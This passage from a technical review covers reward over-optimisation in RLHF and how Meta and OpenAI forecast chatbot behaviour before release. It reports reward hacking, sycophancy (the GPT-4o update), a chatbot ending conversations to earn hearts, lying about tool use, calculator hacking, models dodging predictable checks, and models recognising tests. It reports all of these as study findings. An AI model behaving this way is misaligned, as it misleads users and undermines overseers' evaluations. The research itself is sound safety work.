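σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

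Whichever is smaller, the divergence budget K or the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, sets the limit. The proof treats them separately.

When the budget limits divergence, the original policy earns the average reward because it chooses without regard to reward. A standard inequality implies that a policy diverging from it by K nats can earn at most K/t + tσ²/2 more, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

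A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The data contain no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the 2pM relevant answers. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A well-designed dataset can come close to the limit. Aouad and colleagues rank about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, so 300,000 comparisons would cover 774 answers. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers at random and gives the user the best one. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The result also holds when the labels are noisy, though it may take more comparisons.

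#### The experiment

The researchers tested the effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers per question. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each preference model, the researchers applied best-of-n to 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also tried *tilting*, an idealised version of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

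They then checked which function of M best described how this peak rises. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each function explained in four of the ten settings.

| Preference model, labels, method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
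| 4B, exact, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two functions have nearly the same shape over this range. With exact labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger preference models but not for the smallest.

Larger datasets contained more questions, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest covered only two questions. A developer who collects one comparison for each of 300,000 questions might see a different pattern. The gold scores also did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes, which makes the good fit more impressive. Neither method involved training a chatbot, so the formula still needs testing with real reinforcement learning.

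#### What the formula implies for a developer

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the budget K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M. If the best n is 64 with 10,000 comparisons, it should be about 128 with 20,000. The budget then rises from 3.2 to 3.9 nats, but the gain grows with the square root of the budget, so it rises by only about 10 per cent.

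A developer can't use the rule to decide where to start, because nobody knows p for a real chatbot. The formula also gives only an upper limit on what any policy could achieve, so it allows for a plateau but does not predict when optimising against a particular preference model will start to do harm. The researchers found the best n from gold scores, but a developer has to find it with new human labels.

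### Limiting divergence during training

Developers who use reinforcement learning commonly subtract a *KL penalty*, a multiple of the divergence, from the preference model's score. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the preference model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

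A more recent test shows that training can still go wrong when a penalty prevents a collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama language models against preference models built from the same two families. They matched the two preference models for accuracy, at 79.8 per cent on held-out comparisons, and used the average of two gold models as the truth.

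With a standard penalty, the gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. But between 41 and 66 per cent of the final gain in the preference model's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. In one run the gold score stopped improving at step 370 of 600, and almost all of the later rise in the preference model's score was spurious. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a decline, but only a single run with a looser penalty supports this.

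The models' behaviour also changed greatly while the average stayed stable. The researchers asked the models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that do not exist.

| Language model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama, before training | 21% | 95% |
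| Qwen, trained on Qwen's scores | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen's scores | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama's scores | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, trained on Llama's scores | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen preference model gave higher scores to confidently stated details, so language models trained on it invented such details almost every time. The Llama preference model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained on it typically explained how to look something up instead of answering. The two preference models were equally accurate on held-out comparisons, so a developer could not have predicted either of these opposite habits from accuracy alone.

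### Fresh labels from the new policy

Optimisation produces answers unlike those in the preference model's training data. A direct remedy is to stop, collect labels on the new answers, retrain the preference model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if the developer does this k times over a total distance d. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the k rounds together gain

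d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of retraining is βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a chatbot of 410 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below the original chatbot's score. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed for chatbots that restarted from the original each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

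The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds, but this also gave the preference model four times as much data. Versions that kept the amount of data constant still did much better than the first round, which suggests that labelling fresh answers helps too.

Restarting from the original chatbot was safer than continuing from the latest one, because chatbots that had already learned to exploit a preference model often did not recover when the researchers gave them a better preference model. A developer who discovers over-optimisation late may therefore have to discard the trained version as well as correct the scores.

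Wang and colleagues collected the better judgments during training instead of between rounds, by checking a random share of answers with the gold models. A checked answer received its gold score in place of the preference model's score, minus a penalty if the preference model had overrated it by an unusually large amount. With the expected penalty held constant, checking 20 per cent of answers gave a win rate about 4 percentage points higher than checking 2 per cent with a penalty ten times as large. Rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks.

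Having people do these checks would be expensive. Each run generated about 307,000 answers, so checking 20 per cent would take more than 61,000 human judgments. Choosing which answers to check did not make the checks more efficient. When the researchers checked only answers that one preference model scored well above another, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check. They interpret this as a first sign that language models learn to avoid predictable checks.

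A developer with only a few extra labels can use them to decide how much to trust each score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models and uses a small number of gold-scored answers to choose how much weight to give each one. For mathematics problems, known correct answers can replace the gold scores.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can also train several preference models and average their scores, in the hope that an answer which fools one model will not fool the others. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

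σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single model's variance, σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models cut it only to 0.625σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.5σ². In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimate that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Preference models share errors because they learn from similar material. If people in the training data prefer long answers, every model trained on those data can learn to overrate length. Models built from the same language model also start with the same gaps in knowledge. In earlier experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately, though some errors still affected every member.

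Developers often treat disagreement between models as a warning, but this misses errors that all the models share. If five models all score an answer 0.9, the answer may deserve that score, or it may deserve 0.5 and all five overrate it. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality to tell them apart.

Harder optimisation also offsets the benefit of an ensemble. When errors are independent across answers and normally distributed, the largest error among K answers grows roughly as √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. Halving v therefore offsets an increase from 16 answers to 256, but not a larger one.

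*Pessimistic scoring* uses the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average, or subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. If three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.67 and the pessimistic score is 0.3. This penalises answers that only some models overrate, but if all three overrate an answer, the lowest score is also too high. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same idea to DPO by taking the lowest of the scores that several trained chatbots imply.

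The measured benefits of combining preference models have been modest. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and used five preference models to choose one. Choosing by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single model. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores gave 10.8 per cent, as did penalising answers on which the models disagreed. None of these differences was statistically significant. About 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so every method missed most of the problems it could have got right. Averaging did produce much less inflated scores for the chosen answers than single models did.

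Wolf and colleagues combined the preference models from successive rounds by taking either the average or the lowest of their scores. With models of 70 million parameters, the average was no better than the latest model alone. With models of 160 million, both methods improved substantially and came close to the results from pooling all the labels. Pooling needs only one preference model during training, so it is simpler if the developer has kept the labels.

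### A separate model for the final evaluation

The score used to select an answer should not also be used to measure its quality. Language models used as judges can give the same answer different scores on different occasions, and best-of-n tends to pick an answer whose score happened to be too high. If 16 answers are equally good and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is too high by 1.77 on average.

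Scoring the winner once more removes this error. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that the new score is right on average if the judge's scores are independent and their distribution does not change. With one score per answer, best-of-16 needs 17 scores instead of 16. A developer who has only a fixed set of scores, such as three for each answer, has to leave some out of the selection, because Shah and Li also prove that no formula can give an unbiased estimate in every case if selection uses all three. The developer can choose the winner with two scores, evaluate it with the third, and repeat this so that each score is used once for evaluation.

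Scoring an answer again with the same judge does not correct a consistent error, such as overrating apologies. The developer therefore needs a different model for the final evaluation, preferably one from another family and with different training data. Wang and colleagues found that preference models scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high compared with answers from another family. This bias is small, but it is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

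Evaluators from different model families may also disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two such evaluators, neither of which had helped to select the answers. The evaluators' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two tended slightly towards opposite rankings. Without human labels, the developer cannot know which evaluator to trust.

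The separate preference model is an independent check only while the developer does not optimise against it. If a team trains thirty versions and releases the one that scores best in the final evaluation, that selection will inflate the final score too.

### What a gold model can miss

The main objection to these experiments is that a gold model is itself a learned model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. If the gold model gives high scores to confident but false answers, the preference model learns to do the same. Optimisation then makes such answers more common and raises both scores, so the experiment records an improvement even though people would judge the answers to be worse.

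This makes reassuring results less reliable than alarming ones. A falling gold score shows that the preference model has failed to reproduce even a judge that is consistent and easy to imitate. But quality as people judge it may already be falling when the gold score levels off, as it did for Wang and colleagues. Their two gold models are weak checks on each other because they belong to the same series and their scores correlate at 0.925. Judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold models on about 86 per cent of pairs, but the comparison involved no people.

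Tasks with answers that a computer can check avoid the objection, though most of what users want from a chatbot has no such answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal questions, using a proxy for correctness as the reward. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Over-optimisation therefore does not depend on using a learned gold model as the judge.

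Other researchers have used strong language models instead of human judges. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used GPT-4o because human evaluation was too slow and expensive to follow a model through training. Unlike a gold model, these judges had not labelled the data, so they could detect different errors, but they may still miss what people would object to.

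Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. Each item had ratings from several people. One person's ratings played the part of the preference model, and the average of the others served as the truth. The researchers increased the weight of highly rated items step by step and calculated how the true average changed. For small divergences, they prove that

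gain ≈ A√KL + B × KL

where A depends on how closely the scores follow human ratings, and B on how this relation changes among the highest scores. When B is negative, this has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores.

Estimates of A and B from 30 per cent of the items predicted the gain on the rest better than A alone. A developer could therefore forecast the benefit of mild optimisation from a few hundred rated answers. But the tests stopped at a divergence of 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. Choi and colleagues also trained language models with DPO and found about half the gain that reweighting would have produced at the same divergence, as measured by a reward model rather than people. The human ratings therefore support the beginning of the curve but not its peak or decline. The best evidence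 from people about those later stages comes from chatbots that companies have already released.

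## Forecasts and failures in released chatbots

Meta and OpenAI have each compared what they expected of a chatbot with what happened when people used it. In 2025, Meta described training a chatbot to earn heart reactions, and OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In 2026, OpenAI reported how accurate its pre-release forecasts of its models' misbehaviour had been.

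### Predicting heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold one of its messages to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on these hearts. They used it to predict how new versions of the chatbot would do, then trained the chatbot on the model's scores.

Users give hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers chose hearts because they are clearly positive, Meta has enough traffic to collect many of them, and people who gave more hearts were more likely to come back. They compared new users' behaviour on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each person wrote. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same difference in the thumbs-up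 ratio was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7 per cent lower odds.

People who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts and come back more often regardless of what it wrote. Ten points is also a very large difference for such a rare reaction. If the ratio is a share of all messages, a rise from 0.10 to 0.13 per cent would correspond to an increase of only about 0.02 per cent in the odds of returning. The comparison gives some reason to prefer hearts to thumbs-up, but little reason to expect that earning more hearts would keep more users.

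The preference model was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adapted to output the probability of a heart. Its input was up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the chatbot's reply. A random million messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10 per cent had one. This made the predicted probabilities far too high. They averaged 0.022 for the chatbot later used as a baseline, when the real rate was about 0.001. The scores could still be used to predict which version would earn more hearts. When a random message with a heart was compared with a random one that had none, both from later conversations, the message with the heart scored higher 85 per cent of the time.

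Each heart came from a different conversation, so the model never saw people choose between two answers to the same question. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But every answer in that dataset had a label, whereas 99.9 per cent of messages on Meta AI get no heart, and most users who don't give one have not said they disliked the answer.

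The researchers then used the direct method to test how well the model could forecast live results. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none optimised for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts, and the model scored the answers. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in heart rate in its live A/B test was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to luck.

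Meta removed the numbers from the published plot, so readers cannot see how much the versions differed. One or two unusually good or bad versions can produce a high correlation even if the model often ranks similarly good versions in the wrong order. Han and colleagues report similar success with several other reactions, but warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict.

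They recommend using the score to block any new version that would earn fewer hearts, and checking helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy separately. The separate checks are needed because the model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

### Training the chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on the heart score. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

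| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score, offline | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for live change | – | 0.7 to 18.7% | 18.7 to 37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person may write many, so the true intervals are probably wider. The moderate version's gain could be due to chance, but the aggressive version's gain is much less likely to be.

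The offline scores rose by 18 and 33 per cent, more than the live heart rate did, but within both intervals. The forecast was therefore reasonably accurate even for chatbots trained to raise the score. In the laboratory experiments with gold models, true preference eventually fell as optimisation continued, but Meta's heart rate was still rising at the highest weight tested.

The researchers calculated that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores matter. The baseline scored 0.07 higher than the moderate version and 0.25 higher than the aggressive one, which implies that its answer would win about 52 and 56 per cent of the time, respectively. On a test of dangerous requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.4 per cent to just under 13 per cent in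 both versions.

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message.

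In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, but goodbyes cannot explain most of the 28 per cent rise. If adding "bye" really doubled a message's chance of a heart, increasing the share of such messages from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would raise the overall rate of hearts by only about 2 per cent. The rest must have come from other changes, probably mainly the warmer tone. A reviewer who removed the goodbyes, the most visible symptom, would therefore leave most of the effect of training on hearts in place.

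The preference model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, so its errors were only part of the problem. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and a heart is weak evidence that an answer was correct or useful. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would reward a chatbot for sounding affectionate and ending conversations.

The model also made its own errors. When a user greeted the chatbot, for example, the model scored a reply saying it had been nice to chat above one offering help. It had apparently learned that users give hearts to farewells, but not that they do so only when they are leaving. More training data might correct this mistake, but it would not change what people use hearts for.

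The aggressive chatbot would have passed both a rule that blocked versions with a lower heart score and a live test that counted only hearts. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the three versions were equally likely to return, so it is unclear whether the change was good or bad for users overall. For future training, they suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that the helpfulness model rates highly. When training adds the scores together, a high enough heart score can make up for an unhelpful answer.

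### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

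OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's main account of the causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks user feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the effects worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly.

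OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before release, offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good, and the small number of people who tried the new version in live A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not report sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch review had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

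OpenAI's A/B tests normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and product usage. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings makes the model flatter more, and a test that counts them records an improvement. A simulator that predicted the A/B test perfectly would therefore have scored the update as an improvement too.

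In response, OpenAI changed its review so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. This addresses the weakness in short-term ratings, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to observe and, judging by Meta's experience with retention, is harder for a model to predict.

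### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave after release by having it continue real ChatGPT conversations, while a second model, the grader, checks its answers for faults. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared such forecasts, some of them made retrospectively, with real traffic for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and graders for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

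The graders detect misbehaviour, not user preference, but the study tests whether conversations with an old model can stand in for those a new model will have. Developers assume they can when they use a preference model to score a new model's answers to logged questions.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, a day before they looked at the results. Afterwards they corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the simulation look better than it was. The final comparison is therefore a less strict test than one based on forecasts fixed entirely before release.

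#### Direction of change

The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests for nine kinds of prohibited content. Those tests use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. With nine kinds of content and three releases, there were 27 changes to predict.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
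| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The simulation predicted large changes better than the difficult prompts did, but was no better at predicting small ones. Three of the six errors on large changes from the difficult prompts were ties, because neither the old nor the new model produced any extremist content in the test. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted 84 per cent of large changes.

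Before release, a developer can see which predicted changes are large but not which real changes will be. Across these nine categories, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold 12 times, and the published rates show that it got the direction right in 10 of them. That is accurate enough to help a safety team decide where to look first. Both errors were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted that it would produce much less violent content and give less help with violent crime than GPT-5.1, but the real rate of violent content hardly changed and the rate of help with violent crime rose.

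#### Predicted rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Across all categories and releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some faults are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.88 with the published rates, while repeating the rates measured for GPT-5.2 would have given 0.87. The typical error was also about the same for both.

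Williams and colleagues included this previous-rate forecast as a baseline, and the simulation did not beat it overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average logarithmic loss was slightly higher. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold and in only 3 of the other 9. Some of the individual results were very different from each other:

| Faults per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
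|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would roughly triple, while a forecast based on the previous rate would have assumed no change. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. Common faults affect the average loss most, so these two results largely offset each other. The result for calculator hacking helped make the simulation's average loss higher than that of the previous-rate forecast.

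Simulation can reveal a new fault without accurately predicting how common it will be. One example is *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it were searching. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, but when Williams and colleagues ran the method retrospectively on GPT-5.1, the first model with this fault, an automated search of the simulated answers found it.

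### Old contexts and imperfect environments

A forecast can be wrong because people say different things to the new model or because the test environment differs from the live service. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and replayed it on its own conversations as well as on those of GPT-5.2. The overall error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old contexts / rate on new contexts) × (rate on new contexts / real rate)

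The first ratio compares the two simulated rates, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second ratio compares a simulation on the right conversations with the live service, so it measures the effect of the test environment. If old conversations halved the rate of a fault and the test environment doubled it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

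Differences between the test environment and the live service caused most of the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the test answers with different software from the live service, and they have since changed this. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model can't safely edit real files or send real messages.

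This is encouraging for other offline evaluations, because a company can improve its test environment but cannot know what people will say to a new product. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same chatbot, and a new voice interface or a feature that attracts different users could change the conversations much more.

A model's conversations change over time. For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's instructions during this period, so not all of the variation came from users. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although they used longer periods for their own forecasts.

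A preference model might forecast less accurately, even though using old contexts had little effect. OpenAI's grader labelled both the simulated answers and the real ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless joke in 10,000 answers as harassment, it would do so before and after release, and the forecast could still perfectly match the rate measured after release. With a preference model, the developer would compare predicted reactions with what users did, so any error in the model would make the forecast less accurate.

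The simulation also stops after one answer. OpenAI tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement for these faults, most of which a grader can see in a single answer. User satisfaction may depend more on later turns. For example, replaying single answers could show that Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often, but not how people reacted or whether they gave up on their task.

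#### Later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its later reports show how hard it is to keep checking forecasts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in April, calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its biases are sometimes significant. By July the simulation was much closer to the live service. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

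But after these improvements, the new measurements of real traffic were not comparable with the earlier estimates, so the old forecasts for GPT-5.5 could not be checked fairly. To learn how accurate its forecasts are, a company would need to keep the old graders and software running, even after building better ones, until it has the results.

OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both would cancel. OpenAI predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of answers and that harmful answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It tested each category at the 10 per cent level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

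#### Models that recognise a test

A replayed conversation is useful only if the model behaves as it would with a real user. Real openings are better for this than invented tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and nearly all of those from traditional tests.

Work with coding agents is harder to replay because the model may call hundreds of tools. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge mistook the simulated work for real work 49.5 per cent of the time when the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, and 11.6 per cent of the time without that access. A rate of 50 per cent would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

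Newer models may be more likely to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was 57 per cent when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this recognition, so the recognition visible in their reasoning does not explain Astra's better result. Both models could still look safer than they are if they sometimes recognised a test without writing it down.

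### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each new model wrote a final answer for 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a particular fault, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

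*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. Old conversations could also reveal a new fault, since GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use, although the WildChat users had been talking to much earlier models.

The method worked worst in the six categories of fault that involve using tools or carrying out long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. An outside researcher could therefore use WildChat to look for common faults in ordinary chat, but not to estimate how often a coding agent will lie about its work.

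Even with private data, OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles so many conversations that a much rarer fault could still affect thousands of people.

### Comparing the evidence

Meta's study is the only one of the three that checks a model of user preference against users' own reactions. It covers ten earlier versions of one chatbot and three specially trained ones, all judged by one type of reaction that users rarely give. OpenAI's forecasting study contains many more comparisons, but they come from only three releases. A fault in the test software can affect many categories at once, so 60 forecasts for three releases provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones would.

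Meta and OpenAI also differ in how much outsiders can check. Meta removed the figures behind its correlation of 0.95, so outsiders can't calculate how often the preference model would have picked the better of two versions. OpenAI published forecast and real rates for each category, so readers can see that repeating the old rates would have predicted the real ones about as well. Outsiders can't examine the private conversations or repeat the labelling in either case. WildChat is a partial substitute for studying misbehaviour, but it doesn't include the ratings that real users would have given to the new answers.

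The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal may have been a major or minor cause of its failure. To measure the signal's contribution, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two versions. The company reports no such experiment and describes its explanation as an early assessment.

Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so they are better evidence than the GPT-4o update that training on users' approval can change a chatbot in unwanted ways. However, the changes Meta observed were milder than the sycophancy in GPT-4o. The GPT-4o case shows more clearly how such a change can get through a company's review, since OpenAI released the update to everyone after favourable offline tests and A/B results, although testers had doubts.
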